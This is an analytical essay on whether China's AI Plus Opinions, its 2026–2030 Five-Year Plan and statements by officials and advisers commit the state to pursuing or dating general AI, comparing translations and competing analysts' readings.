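The State Council's most ambitious passage is clause 7, the first of the supporting measures. It tells officials to strengthen research on the basic theory of AI and to "support multi-path technology exploration and underlying model architecture innovation". This recalls the "new paths" to general AI in Beijing's 2023 measures and the "other paths" in Anhui's plan, but the State Council does not say what the exploration should lead to. The call for new architectures suggests that it wants to improve on today's models as well as spread their use. The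 rest of the clause is closer to product development and covers cheaper training, better handling of complex tasks and a smoother user experience.

Two other clauses relate to frontier research. In clause 9, the State Council asks for breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters. In clause 12, on talent, it encourages researchers to explore AI's "uncharted territories" (无人区), the expression Xi used in 2018. It doesn't specify in either clause what the clusters should produce or what the researchers should find.

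The science section is less ambitious about AGI than it sounds. The State Council wants AI to speed up discoveries "from zero to one", the usual Chinese phrase for original breakthroughs. It asks physicists and biologists to use AI, which may transform their fields without making AI itself more general.

The clause on work also gives a clue to what the drafters expected. In CSET's translation, officials should strengthen "the application of AI in employment risk assessment". The Chinese (加强人工智能应用就业风险评估) more naturally means that they should assess the risks that using AI poses to employment, because the sentence goes on to speak of reducing the impact on jobs. So the State Council foresaw that AI would displace some workers. It proposes training, re-employment and steering innovation towards areas that create jobs, so it assumes that people will still have plenty of work to move to. Planners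 who expected AGI by 2035 would have had reason to prepare for greater job losses.

### Which of Johnson's quotations concern AGI

Johnson reads the same document very differently in his essay for the Jamestown Foundation. He writes that by making agents and foundation models the basis of an intelligent economy, the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". He also argues that the milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 confirm AGI as a goal of the leadership. These are the passages he relies on:

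| Passage Johnson cites | What the State Council wants | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| AI will "reshape" production and daily life | AI in every industry | Deployment |
| New smart devices and agents | Wide use by 2027 and 2030 | Deployment |
| Large models for science | Researchers building and using them | Partly capability, in one domain |
| New AI-driven ways of doing research | Scientists using AI | Deployment |
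| "AI-native" companies | Companies organised around AI | Deployment |
| Models and agents "as a service" | Suppliers renting AI to customers | Deployment |
| "Human–machine symbiosis" in governance | City systems, government paperwork, public tenders | Deployment |

None of the seven concerns general capability. Johnson says AI-native companies should have operating logics "rooted in general intelligence", but he added the word "general". The Chinese phrase (基于人工智能) means only "based on AI", so the passage describes a company that builds its business around software.

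Agents are his best example. An agent that can handle contracts, customs forms and insurance claims needs broader abilities than a program that recognises faces. The State Council wanted such agents nearly everywhere by 2030, so it was counting on models getting better. But companies can also build a separate narrow agent for each of those jobs, and these would count towards the penetration rate too.

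Johnson does not quote clause 7, the passage that would have helped him most.

### An alternative to the race, or half of one strategy

On the application-first reading, China has chosen different goals for AI from America's. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, a 2026 commentary, describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products such as cars and robots. It presents AI Plus as one of the policies that steer them towards adoption and physical products, and calls the Chinese approach "a fundamentally different bet" on how AI will shape the future. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* similarly contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Chan adds that Chinese policy documents have timelines for adoption but none for an explosive jump in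 what AI can do, which is true of AI Plus.

The Brookings commentary offers a second explanation, which weakens the first. American export controls and a shortage of money make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match their American rivals in computing power. If so, China's emphasis on applications may reflect these constraints more than its leaders' preferences. A government that badly wanted AGI but lacked the chips would also encourage efficient models and look for returns from the models it already had.

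Johnson argues that Beijing is pursuing both applications and AGI, with frontier breakthroughs and broad deployment as "inseparable pillars" of its strategy. Deployment brings in revenue and political legitimacy for the Party. Frontier research frees China from dependence on foreign technology and, in his account, opens the way to AGI under Chinese control. Under the new nationwide system, the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn the breakthroughs into products on a large scale.

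The Opinions support part of this argument better than Johnson's own quotations do. In their section on science and technology, the State Council says that new research should support applications and that demand for new applications should drive breakthroughs in science and technology (以新的应用需求牵引科技创新突破). This is very close to Johnson's claim that each pillar strengthens the other. State media also linked the two. Science and Technology Daily's *Promoting the Effective Implementation of the “AI Plus” Initiative* (2025) names "higher-level capabilities" as one of three trends in AI at the time of the plan, though it describes the field rather than setting a goal.

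Johnson claims that deployment and frontier research belong to one strategy, and that the frontier research aims at AGI. The first claim is correct, and it counts against the view that China is content to apply what others invent. AI Plus offers little support for the second, because a state can fund new model designs simply to get AI that is cheaper, more reliable and less dependent on American chips. Chan, who argues against an all-out rush to AGI, can accept the first claim, so his disagreement with Johnson is about the purpose of the research.

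How officials act when the two pillars compete for the same chips, engineers or money will show whether applications come first. If applications are the real goal, officials will favour services that people already use, judge laboratories by their customers and let research lapse when no industry wants it. If AGI is a goal of its own, they will protect some research from those demands and check its progress against milestones for what models can do, which AI Plus does not set.

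### Carrying out the plan in 2026

The programmes that followed the Opinions were mostly practical. Eight central bodies wrote MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, dated 25 December 2025 and posted online on 7 January 2026. Its goals include selecting 1,000 "benchmark enterprises" for others to copy and building a world-leading open-source ecosystem, according to CSET's English translation.

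In March the premier's Government Work Report called for faster use of smart devices and agents and for large-scale commercial use of AI in key sectors. Xinhua's *AI commercial application burgeoning all over China* (2026) summarises these calls and adds that an "AI plus software" programme will follow. The NDRC has also published a roadmap for smart devices and agents, according to MLex's *China lays out plan to boost smart terminals, AI agents*.

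By July 2026 the NDRC and its partners had set up more than 30 national pilot bases and persuaded state-owned companies to open over 1,000 settings where developers could test their products. etnet's *發改委：目前重點行業AI滲透率破80%* (2026) attributes these figures to Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology. etnet also reports that in October the NDRC published a first list of 136 large projects for testing new technology in use. The mining projects alone will open more than 2,800 mines to suppliers of driverless vehicles, sensors and cloud computing. The list goes beyond AI products already on the market to include platforms for developing brain–computer interfaces, but each project has to serve what the NDRC calls a real demand.

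Wang described the next stage on 3 November 2026, in a briefing covered by the technology site IThome. The NDRC would start with dangerous, dirty or exhausting work such as mining, work at height and emergency rescue. It would then build up the pilot bases for whole industries, including manufacturing, energy, transport and medicine, and write more detailed rules for each. He said that the government would let practical applications lead technological innovation (以落地应用牵引技术创新), and Xinhua repeated the phrase on 12 November. Wang described applications as driving research, whereas Johnson's pillars are parallel.

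On 31 July, however, officials had put research first. The NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, began his list of next steps with independent innovation and named four frontier directions: the basic theory of large models, efficient training and use, AI that handles several kinds of data, and agents. UDN's *陸發改委：AI相關行業保持30%以上的高增長* gives this fuller version of his remarks. The order of items in a briefing is weak evidence of priorities, but the list does show that the NDRC had not forgotten clause 7 a year later. It also shows how the NDRC understood the clause, since all four directions would improve the language models and agents that Chinese companies already sell, and none is a search for a different route to general intelligence.

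### Adoption figures that don't agree

In July 2026 two parts of the central government announced very different levels of AI use within a fortnight. On the 7th, Wang put overall AI penetration in key industries above 80%. On the 20th, an MIIT official put it above 30% at the country's major large and medium-sized enterprises, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). Other published figures measure other things again:

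| Source | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NDRC, July 2026 | Over 80% | Key industries |
| MIIT, July 2026 | Over 30% | Major large and medium-sized enterprises |
| MIIT, for 2025 | Over 70% | Business tasks at 15 leading factories |
| China Daily | 25% | Traditional manufacturing and services |
| China Daily | Under 15% | Small and medium-sized firms |

World Journal's *AI領航… 中國累計建4.3萬智能工廠 樹立轉型標竿* is the source for the 15 factories, which MIIT chose as the country's most advanced. The last two rows come from China Daily's *Empowering the future*, which puts the share among large companies at over 60%, twice MIIT's later figure for large and medium-sized companies.

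The figures of 80% and 30% may both be accurate. An industry might count as "penetrated" once some of its companies use AI, while an enterprise has to use it itself. The NDRC may also have chosen industries that were already highly digital. Wang did not explain how his figure was calculated, and neither does Global Times' *China’s high AI penetration offers a new perspective on global industrial cooperation*, a later commentary that attributes it to digital infrastructure, industrial applications and the growing number of smart factories. The number of smart factories rose from about 43,700 at the end of 2025 to more than 56,000 by November 2026, but these counts don't show what share of all factories are smart.

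The 80% figure does not show that China has already passed its 2027 target. Wang used a different word, 渗透率 (penetration rate), and was speaking of industries, while the target covers devices, agents and other applications.

The National Bureau of Statistics' team in Hefei surveyed 200 local manufacturers of all sizes about how they use AI and what stands in their way, according to a statistics newspaper (魏 2026). The article emphasises successes, and Hefei is not a typical city, since iFlytek is based there. A similar national survey would still be more informative than any of the percentages in the table. Arcesati suggests judging the programme by output per worker in each industry, because a count of installed robots does not measure productivity gains.

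The nearest thing to an official review was Jiang's July press conference on the first half of 2026. Tang (2026), in *AI-related industries maintain over 30% growth in H1*, reports that AI-related industries had grown by over 30%, that AI computing power had reached 2.8 times its level a year earlier, and that users worldwide had downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times. In the published accounts of this briefing and Wang's in November, neither official says how close the country is to 70%. On model capability, Jiang cited the release of several models with more than a trillion parameters. Parameter count measures a model's size, and he gave no measure of how general the models' abilities had become.

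## What does the five-year plan for 2026–2030 say about AGI?

China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026, about half a year after the State Council had left general AI out of AI Plus. The phrase came back in chapter 12, in a section on models and algorithms:

鼓励多模态、智能体、具身智能、群体智能等技术创新，探索通用人工智能发展路径。

Under the plan, officials are to encourage innovation in multimodal AI (which handles text, images and sound together), agents, embodied intelligence and swarm intelligence (many machines or programs working as a group), and to explore development paths for general AI. The plan's wording on this is identical in NPC Observer's *15th Five Year Plan Draft* (2026), the version that went to the legislature, so the delegates did not change it.

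A comma joins the two halves, and the Chinese text doesn't make clear how they relate. The four technologies may themselves be the paths to general AI. If so, the phrase means roughly what it meant in Shanghai's 2025 notice, which also listed embodied and group intelligence, and "AI beyond chatbots" would describe it. The second half may instead be a separate item, in which case general AI is something further off that nobody yet knows how to reach.

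In the next sentence of the plan, the planners promote "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型), their term for today's general-purpose systems, alongside models for particular industries. If "general AI" meant the same thing, they would be exploring how to develop something they were already promoting. "General AI" here therefore probably means a kind of AI that does not exist yet, though the planners do not say that it would match human abilities.

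### How much "explore" asks of officials

Euclera's *15th Five Year Plan*, an English translation of the adopted text, describes the state as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". This is stronger than the Chinese clause, which has no "actively". The planners did use 积极探索 ("actively explore") in the next chapter, about using digital technology to improve local medical services.

They also had much firmer verbs available, as a rough ranking shows:

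| What the planners wrote | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Achieve "decisive breakthroughs" (取得决定性突破), by unconventional measures | Chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials, biomanufacturing |
| "Fully implement" (全面实施) | AI Plus |
| "Accelerate breakthroughs" (加快突破) | The basic theory and core technologies of AI |
| "Promote" (推动) | General-purpose and industry-specific large models |
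| "Study the case for building" (论证建设) | Ultra-large computing clusters |
| "Explore" (探索) | Paths to general AI |

Elsewhere in the plan, officials are to "explore" spring and autumn holidays for schoolchildren, rules on who owns works made by AI, and "sandboxes" in which companies can test products under lighter regulation. In each case the planners allow officials to try something without promising results. Funding one small study of general AI would be enough to comply, and it would be hard to show that an official who funded none had failed to.

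The planners name no experiment, machine or number for general AI, and the technology's immaturity does not fully explain why the instruction is so loose. Commercial fusion power doesn't exist either, yet they ask for experiments with burning deuterium–tritium plasma and tests of several technical routes. In quantum computing, they want a fault-tolerant universal machine. For some other goals they give quantities, such as about 110 gigawatts of operating nuclear capacity or 500,000 advanced 5G base stations.

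General AI is also missing from the planners' list of future industries, which consists of quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain–computer interfaces, embodied intelligence and 6G. The omission could affect its funding, because the planners promise the listed industries growing investment and a way to share the risk.

Someone who wanted to pursue general AI could still find support in the chapters on science. The planners call for new ways to choose and fund "non-consensus" projects, meaning those on which expert reviewers disagree, and for more spending on original and disruptive research. They also want to prepare major national projects with 2035 in view. The adopted text adds a line to the draft about an environment that encourages exploration and tolerates failure. These measures would suit a team with an untested theory of general intelligence, but they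 would also suit teams with untested theories in other fields, such as superconductivity.

The planners leave much of the choice of technical route to others. In DigiChina's expert forum *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Ben Murphy of CSET notes that leading companies are to have "greater autonomy" over technical routes in state-funded projects. Companies and scientists would therefore do most of the exploring. If the state had picked its own path to AGI, it would have less reason to hand over that decision.

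### A second passage, on the brain

Chapter 8 of the plan calls for building a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" (构建类脑通用智能系统). The instruction comes at the end of the item on brain science, the fifth of eight in a box on frontier science. Costigan overlooks this passage when she writes that the clause in chapter 12 is as close as the plan gets to mentioning AGI.

This is arguably the more ambitious of the two passages. "Build" is a firmer verb than "explore", and "large model" does not mean the same thing as "brain-inspired general intelligence". The phrase also recalls Tan Tieniu's 2018 lecture, in which he took the human brain as the model for general AI.

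The rest of the item makes it look less like a programme for AGI, because most of it concerns how the brain works, how to monitor neural activity, and how to prevent and treat brain disease. The planners do not say what the system should be able to do or set a deadline for it. A computer that runs several kinds of task on chips modelled on neurons might satisfy them.

The box's item on AI covers high-performance chips, the software that runs on them, faster exploration of new basic model architectures, interpretable algorithms, and research on data governance and safety. It doesn't mention general AI. Neither does the plan's box on AI Plus, which covers the same six fields as the State Council's 2025 Opinions, from science to global cooperation.

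### Fifty-two mentions and a subdued tone

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. In DigiChina's forum, he concludes that AI has moved from a "sideshow" to a key part of the government's ambitions. Triolo goes further, calling AI the "organizing logic" of a broad industrial transformation. The count is good evidence of how much the leaders care about AI, but it is almost no evidence of their interest in AGI because only one of the 52 mentions refers to general AI.

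Chen (2026) reads the same document differently in *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, a commentary for the Chinese business outlet Caixin. He notes that Chinese developers made seven of the 28 strongest language models on one index that March, and finds the planners' tone on AI "remarkably subdued" by comparison. Caixin's AI-generated summary of the article attributes the caution to fears for the labour market, especially for graduates in technical subjects.

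Chen and Chorzempa can both be right, because tone and frequency are different. Chorzempa also notes the plan's military metaphors and its repeated calls to "accelerate". But the plan's firmest language is about chips and other technologies that China might lose access to, and its language about AI's uses is energetic, so Chen's description fits general AI better than AI as a whole.

The plan's passages on work support the idea that planners were thinking about jobs, though they aren't evidence of fear. Officials are to strengthen AI's job-creating effect, explore new ways for people and machines to work together, and use embodied AI where labour is scarce or the work is dangerous. These measures would make little sense in an economy where machines could do most mental work by 2030.

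The chapter on AI governance is also about present-day AI. It calls for safety assessments and for a system to manage AI's risks throughout its life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It tells officials to punish misuse of data, deepfakes and leaks of private information, all of which are possible with existing software.

*China's Next Technology Push*, from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, describes the plan as prioritizing wide practical use of AI "rather than focusing exclusively on frontier innovation". The plan also includes frontier research.

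The Party's Central Committee set the political direction for the plan in recommendations it approved on 23 October 2025. Arcesati quotes one of their lines on AI, that China should "lead a paradigm shift in scientific research with AI". Like Xi's similar remark in April 2025, this line is about how scientists work. The planners repeated the idea in the plan's AI Plus box, but even there they wrote only that China should "accelerate exploration" of AI-driven research methods, which is one step firmer than their wording on general AI.

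### What analysts make of the clause

Trivium China had some reason to call the 2026–2030 plan the first "consequential" national policy document to mention AGI. The 2017 AI plan had used the same Chinese phrase, but only as one of dozens of research topics listed in a box. The phrase is now in the main text of a plan that every ministry and province has to work from. However, the planners asked for no more than they did in 2017, and if anything for less, because the 2017 topic at least specified mathematical models and theories.

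Costigan argues in DigiChina's forum that the word "pathways" points to a longer-term goal that will take some years, while officials get economic use out of other kinds of AI. In her view, Beijing has told companies and investors that they may talk about AGI and work on it, but that it should not become China's only approach to AI. She considers this prudent because ruling AGI out would be almost as extreme as insisting that it is about to arrive.

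Her conclusion is hard to reconcile with her translation. She holds that 通用人工智能 means "general-purpose AI" and describes the uses of a tool. If so, the clause is not about AGI and can't show that Beijing takes a measured view of it. Her conclusion requires the more ambitious translation, which the neighbouring sentence on large models also supports. With that translation, her reading of the clause as a distant research aim is the most convincing one available.

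Her other evidence is that the Government Work Report of the same month does not mention general AI. This adds little, since the planners had given the premier no milestone for the year. According to Chorzempa, the premier instead praised Chinese models for leading the development of open-source AI worldwide and promised support for open-source communities. The omission does rule out an urgent AGI programme that the government wanted to announce, but it is equally compatible with general AI being a distant goal or an empty phrase.

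The opening post of the LessWrong thread *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* concludes that the planners probably did not understand AGI, because they gave less than half a sentence in a 140-page document to what the poster considers the most important invention in history. But the planners also gave only a few words to the international research station on the Moon, and not many more to a fault-tolerant quantum computer. Such brevity is normal in a document that also has to cover railways, pensions and irrigation.

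The argument would be stronger if it started from the rest of the plan. Anyone who expected AGI before 2030 would have had to rethink the chapters on employment and education, and the planners did not. This suggests that they don't expect AGI within the period, but it doesn't show that they fail to understand it. Many AI researchers who understand AGI well also think it will come after 2030.

This clause gives little support to the thread's opposite argument, that five-year plans commit resources through officials' promotion. The planners order a system for evaluating what models can do, which might one day provide a yardstick, but they set no level for a model to reach. The poster who passed on the argument also predicted that more concrete policy documents would follow in the coming months.

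### What followed by the end of 2026

Concrete documents followed, mostly about industry and infrastructure. On 7 July, etnet reports, the NDRC's Wang Ruomeng set out five lines of work on AI for 2026–2030: faster independent innovation, applications, cooperation between parts of the industry, international openness, and safety. Under the first, he promised more basic research, along with work on models, computing power and data. He did not connect that research with general AI in the remarks etnet reported.

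Three weeks later Chongqing published its own AI plan for the period. The city government wants a core "intelligent economy" worth more than 250 billion yuan by 2030, as well as the 90% adoption rate it took from AI Plus. It also expects "major breakthroughs" in key technologies, but doesn't specify them in its summary of the goals. Higher officials could judge the city by targets like these, none of which concerns progress towards general intelligence.

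MIIT came closest to taking up the more exploratory parts of the five-year plan. At a press conference on 26 August, vice-minister Xin Guobin said that applications would lead AI development in 2026–2030. According to Xinhua, the ministry will support work on high-end training chips and tackle "frontier technologies such as brain-inspired intelligence and world models". The Chinese verb for "tackle" (攻关), which planners also use for chips, is much stronger than "explore". So the ministry committed itself to research that might bear on AGI. But Xinhua does not mention general AI in its account, and it describes the overall task as moving AI from "technological breakthroughs" to "value creation".

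Officials have already firmed up a tentative line on computing clusters. In March the planners wanted only to study the case for ultra-large clusters. Later in the year, MIIT's plan for the information and communications industry called for the orderly deployment of clusters of 10,000 chips, 100,000 chips and more, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01. If 100,000 chips count as "ultra-large", officials went from studying such clusters to ordering their deployment within months. The same plan used "explore", the verb also used for general AI, for early research on putting computing power in space, which suggests that officials see general AI as similarly early-stage.

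Eight ministries also issued a 22-task plan for strengthening China's industrial base by 2030. etnet reports that the ministries want AI used at every stage of product development and production, and want research on general-purpose and industry-specific large models to support this. Their list of frontier fields includes embodied intelligence but not general AI. The list largely repeats the five-year plan's future industries and adds deep space, the deep sea, the deep earth and the polar regions.

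In the published accounts of these plans and briefings, officials attach no project, budget or deadline to general AI by name. A complete search of research calls and city plans would be stronger evidence, because a ministry can fund the work under a technical label, as Beijing does with its computing vouchers and MIIT may be doing with brain-inspired intelligence. Nine months is also a short time in a five-year plan, though officials acted on clusters, factories and adoption rates sooner than that. The LessWrong poster's prediction has so far come true in those areas, but not for the clause that prompted it.

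## Has the Chinese state or its advisers put a date on AGI?

The national plans, Politburo readouts and speeches by Xi described so far give no date for AGI. The dates they do give are for adoption, industry size and China's rank among other countries. Even Anhui's promised "era of general AI" was an industrial target. A few scientists with some official standing have mentioned ten or twenty years, but none of them was announcing a government forecast.

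In June 2024 Xi reminded China's leading scientists that only 11 years remained until 2035, the deadline for the country to become a great power in science and technology. He listed what such a power needs, including highly original research and a strong body of scientists. He mentioned AI alongside quantum technology and biotechnology, but did not say what AI should be able to do by 2035. The speech is in Beijing Institute of Technology's *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025), a monthly reading guide that the university's Party propaganda department issued to staff and students.

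The guide also carries Xinhua's report of Xi's visit to a Shanghai centre for AI start-ups on 29 April 2025. He said there that AI was advancing at an accelerating pace and entering a period of "explosive development" (爆发式发展). He also joined young researchers at a discussion of "the autonomous evolution of next-generation agents", which sounds similar to the self-improvement that people who expect AGI soon often predict. Xinhua reports that the researchers told him about their work and its industrial uses, but does not say whether anyone mentioned a date. Xi then visited a shop for AI products and asked about the market. "Explosive development" could equally refer to that market or to the models' abilities.

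### Two scientists whom officials heard

Gao Wen, who heads Pengcheng Laboratory, lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. His article *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* appeared on page 9 of the *People's Daily* on 24 February 2025, in a series on studying Xi's thought. It explains Xi's remarks on AI to Party readers, so it carries more weight than an ordinary opinion article.

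Gao writes that AI worldwide is in transition from "weak" to "strong" AI, but doesn't say how long this will take. He expects AI and fast mobile internet to become the basic setting of people's lives first, and places the effects of strong AI in "the longer-term future" (更长远的未来). He expects those effects to be disruptive and far-reaching, and writes that whoever makes the breakthrough first will control what follows. In ChinaTalk's staged debate, the believer quotes the line about the transition as evidence of a race. The rest of the article supports the believer's view that Gao sees high stakes, but not that he expects strong AI soon.

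He is more definite about how general AI will be developed, saying that large models have raised the curtain on it and will remain the main direction for the foreseeable future. But his recommendations are mostly for things China would want regardless of general AI: its own chips, a national computing network, open-source models and applications in fields such as medicine and driving. He proposes no milestones for general or strong AI.

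The article also shows how much a scientist may leave out when writing for the Party's newspaper. Gao co-wrote a paper on the dangers of AGI in 2021, but his 2025 paragraph on ethics does not mention them. He lists data security, algorithmic discrimination, privacy and intellectual property, and calls for research on controlling the risks of large models.

Beijing Institute of Technology's propaganda department made Xi's speeches and readouts required reading and Gao's article optional. The optional list also included a philosophical essay by An Weifu from *Guangming Daily*, another central newspaper. An argues that AI cannot replace workers, that machines may never pass the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to be taken for a person), and that there is no evidence that the "singularity", the point at which machines overtake people, has arrived. He also doubts that AI can judge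 how long to fry an egg in different circumstances. One university's reading list is weak evidence, but a department that had received a Party line on when AGI would arrive would probably not have listed these two articles together.

Tan Tieniu's 2018 lecture to the legislature's standing committee is the other case in which senior officials certainly heard an expert on the subject. Tan told them that general intelligence able to work in any real environment would require "medium- and long-term accumulation of theory and technology". His list of popular misconceptions included the beliefs that AI was about to surpass people completely and that robots would rule the world within 30 years.

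He also gave a reason for not setting a date. He said several of the slumps in AI's history followed unrealistic goals, so planners should set research goals in stages that suit the current state of the science. Officials who took this advice would have kept AGI out of their targets whatever they privately expected. But Tan gave the lecture four years before ChatGPT was released, and he may well have changed his mind about the timing since.

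### Estimates of ten to twenty years

The clearest estimate comes from a text on large models by Tsinghua University's AI institute, written between ChatGPT's release and July 2024. Its author thinks "true" general AI is still a long way off and may take ten or even twenty years, or until roughly 2033 to 2044. The author doesn't treat passing the Turing test as enough for "true" general AI, because the text credits ChatGPT with being the first system to pass it. An thinks machines may never pass that test. Tsinghua is a state university, but this is a researcher's estimate, not a government forecast.

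At a technology conference in May 2023, Bai Chunli, a former president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called the next five to ten years a key period for AI, according to Huanqiu's *2030年我国人工智能核心产业规模将超过1万亿元* (2023). For 2030, he forecast the size of the market, with China's core AI industry exceeding a trillion yuan, the same sum as in the 2017 AI plan, and the worldwide market reaching $16 trillion. He said that large areas of basic theory were still unexplored, which suggests that he didn't think the science was nearly finished.

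State researchers also discuss AGI by name when they write about the United States. In *美国“星际之门项目”对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示*, Li and Yang (2025) describe Stargate, an American plan for very large data centres, as an attempt to speed up the development of AGI and so secure America's technological dominance. They work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institute for science policy, and the science ministry commissioned the project behind their paper. They recommend a much broader programme for China than a Stargate of its own, with more research funding, faster use of AI in industry, better laws, efforts to bring Chinese talent home and a larger part in writing international rules. By April 2025, then, researchers working for a ministry thought Americans were trying to build AGI, but their advice was close to existing policy.

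CAICT, the MIIT think tank, also discusses AGI in its January 2026 report. A month later, the official English-language newspaper China Daily published *Superintelligence development* (2026), which included an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng thinks that superintelligence may develop self-awareness, so people should help it develop empathy and a moral sense. He is worried about how people build superintelligence and warns against an arms race. He says that someone may build the first superintelligence without international cooperation, but that making it safe for everyone will require countries to cooperate.

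These views come from a handful of prominent people, and prominent scientists are often more optimistic, or more alarmed, than their colleagues. A survey asking a known sample of Chinese researchers when machines would match people at most tasks would be better evidence. The nearest substitute in these sources is a reader's comment under ChinaTalk's debate. The commenter, who has taken part in unofficial AI dialogues, thinks sceptics outnumber believers. The comment dates from 2025 or later and reflects only the people who attended those dialogues.

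### Zhu Songchun's proposal for a national programme

Zhu Songchun, a computer scientist at Peking University, has argued more openly than any other adviser for a state programme to build AGI. He directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and sits on the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets each March alongside the legislature. Its members can submit proposals to the government but can't order it to act on them.

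In March 2023 Zhu proposed that China raise AGI to the level of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme that had given it nuclear weapons, missiles and a first satellite by 1970. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’* translates his argument. He called AGI the strategic high ground of international competition for the next ten to twenty years and compared its influence to that of an atomic bomb in information technology. He said many Chinese experts had thought AGI unreachable six months earlier, but ChatGPT had made it seem within reach to the public. He wanted national planners to set up clusters of laboratories, companies and investment funds under Chinese control.

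Zhu used "ten to twenty years" to describe how long countries would compete over AGI, not to forecast when it would arrive. He presumably expected AGI to matter within that time, since few people would call for a programme like the one that built the bomb if they thought the result was a century away. He also stood to gain, because a national AGI programme would have brought money and standing to an institute like his.

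Other delegates that spring made requests that suited their own businesses. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, wanted large companies and research institutes to form a Chinese equivalent of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Liu Qingfeng, who runs iFlytek, asked for a public computing platform and a shared store of training data. They wanted help catching up in large models, the technology behind the newly famous ChatGPT.

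China has not given AGI the public status that Zhu asked for. The Politburo mentioned general AI eight weeks after his proposal but announced no programme. Zhu may have helped to put the phrase in circulation, but excitement about ChatGPT is enough to explain both his proposal and the Politburo's mention. In early 2025 ChinaTalk found that Xi had invoked the spirit of the bomb programme in general terms but had not applied it to AGI, and saw no sign of a national effort to concentrate resources on AGI. In the 2026 five-year plan, the government asks officials only to "explore" paths to general AI. Liu's more modest requests did better. Within three months, Beijing's city government promised the kind of help he wanted, including public computing centres and pooled data, though it may not have been responding to him.

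By January 2025 Zhu was warning against the American account of AGI. *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Yuan, 2025) reports an interview in which Zhu told a news outlet under a state-run press agency that the United States presents data, computing power and chips as barriers that other countries cannot overcome. He said that people who believe this lose confidence, invest cautiously and send their capital to America, which then really does pull further ahead. He wanted China to stop copying American large models and pursue general AI by a different method, which he calls "small data, big tasks".

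Zhu's warning was therefore about method and morale, and he remained as committed to AGI as before. He spoke of "the era of general AI" as though it had begun or soon would, but gave no year. The translation of Yuan's article obscures his commitment to AGI a little by using "general purpose AI", because Chinese writers usually intend the modest sense. Zhu means something more ambitious. He says general AI must be able to complete an unlimited range of tasks, find tasks for itself and act on its own values, and he measures it with a test modelled on those for human infants.

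Zhu went further in a conversation on the state broadcaster CGTN, transcribed in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*. He said most company people who talk about AGI have not researched it deeply and use the term to raise money. He then described his institute's creation, Tongtong, as "really the first AGI agent", though he has as much reason as any entrepreneur to claim the term for his own work. Tongtong is a simulated child who started in a small room with toys on a table. Her makers later added a three-bedroom apartment, a family with a younger brother, a kindergarten and finally a virtual town, where she has to work out whom to ask about a problem.

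If Tongtong counts as AGI, then AGI already exists and its date needs no forecast. Writers in the official press also disagree about whether general AI exists yet. In the *People's Daily* in March 2025, Rong Ke wrote as though general AI technology were already available, saying that it supports the creation of scenes in virtual reality. According to a commentary on 环球网 from the same year, large models have only laid the foundation for general AI. The commentary defines general AI as a system that learns efficiently and can set and complete its own tasks in complex, changing surroundings, which is very close to Zhu's definition. A ministry that wanted to publish a date would first have to choose between these meanings.

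### What official statements about jobs assume

A government that expected AGI within a few years would have to rethink wages, pensions and schooling. Its employment plans are therefore indirect evidence of what it expects, whether or not they use the phrase "general AI".

On 25 April 2025, the day of its study session on AI, the Politburo also met to discuss the economy. It listed stabilising employment first among its aims and promised that companies badly hit by tariffs could recover more of their unemployment insurance contributions if they kept their staff. The leaders named the trade war with the United States as the employment problem and did not mention AI as a threat to jobs.

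Three days later Xi spoke at the centenary of China's trade union federation. The published text of the speech does not mention AI. Xi asked workers to keep up with the technological revolution through lifelong learning, and said that the status and role of the working class must not be shaken, however times change. He also wanted labour, skills and knowledge to count for more in how the country distributes income. A planner who expected AGI soon would worry about the opposite, since people's skills would lose value once machines had them too.

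The speech is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Communist Party claims to rule on behalf of the working class and its leader would have found it hard to tell an audience of model workers that machines might soon replace them.

The planning documents are more useful because officials have to act on them. The State Council begins its AI Plus Opinions by looking forward to an economy based on "human–machine collaboration" (人机协同). The retraining measures in that document and the job-creation measures in the five-year plan both assume that people will have time to learn new skills and will then have other work to go to.

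China's shrinking workforce also gives officials a reason to welcome automation. Tan told the legislators that an "intelligence dividend" could make up for the loss of the "demographic dividend", the growth that China used to get from having many people of working age. If AI replaces workers about as fast as they retire, a government can encourage it without much fear of unemployment. But if AI becomes able to do most mental work in a few years, tens of millions of office workers would lose their jobs long before they were due to retire.

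At least one senior official has predicted a larger upheaval. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science who led China's delegation to the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, said in the summer of 2023 that ChatGPT would usher in a "new industrial revolution" with significant effects on labour, according to CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*. An Weifu's essay also compares AI to an industrial revolution, but to argue that there is little to fear. He writes that each wave of machinery, from steam to computers, turned old occupations into new ones, and that AI is now creating work for machine-learning engineers and drone operators.

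The employment texts are reasonable evidence that the government isn't preparing for AGI by 2030. They provide little evidence about 2040, since a five-year plan doesn't have to address a problem that may come ten years after it ends. A labour ministry estimate of how many jobs AI will remove, in which occupations and by when, would be a better test than general promises of retraining.

### Why a missing date is weak evidence

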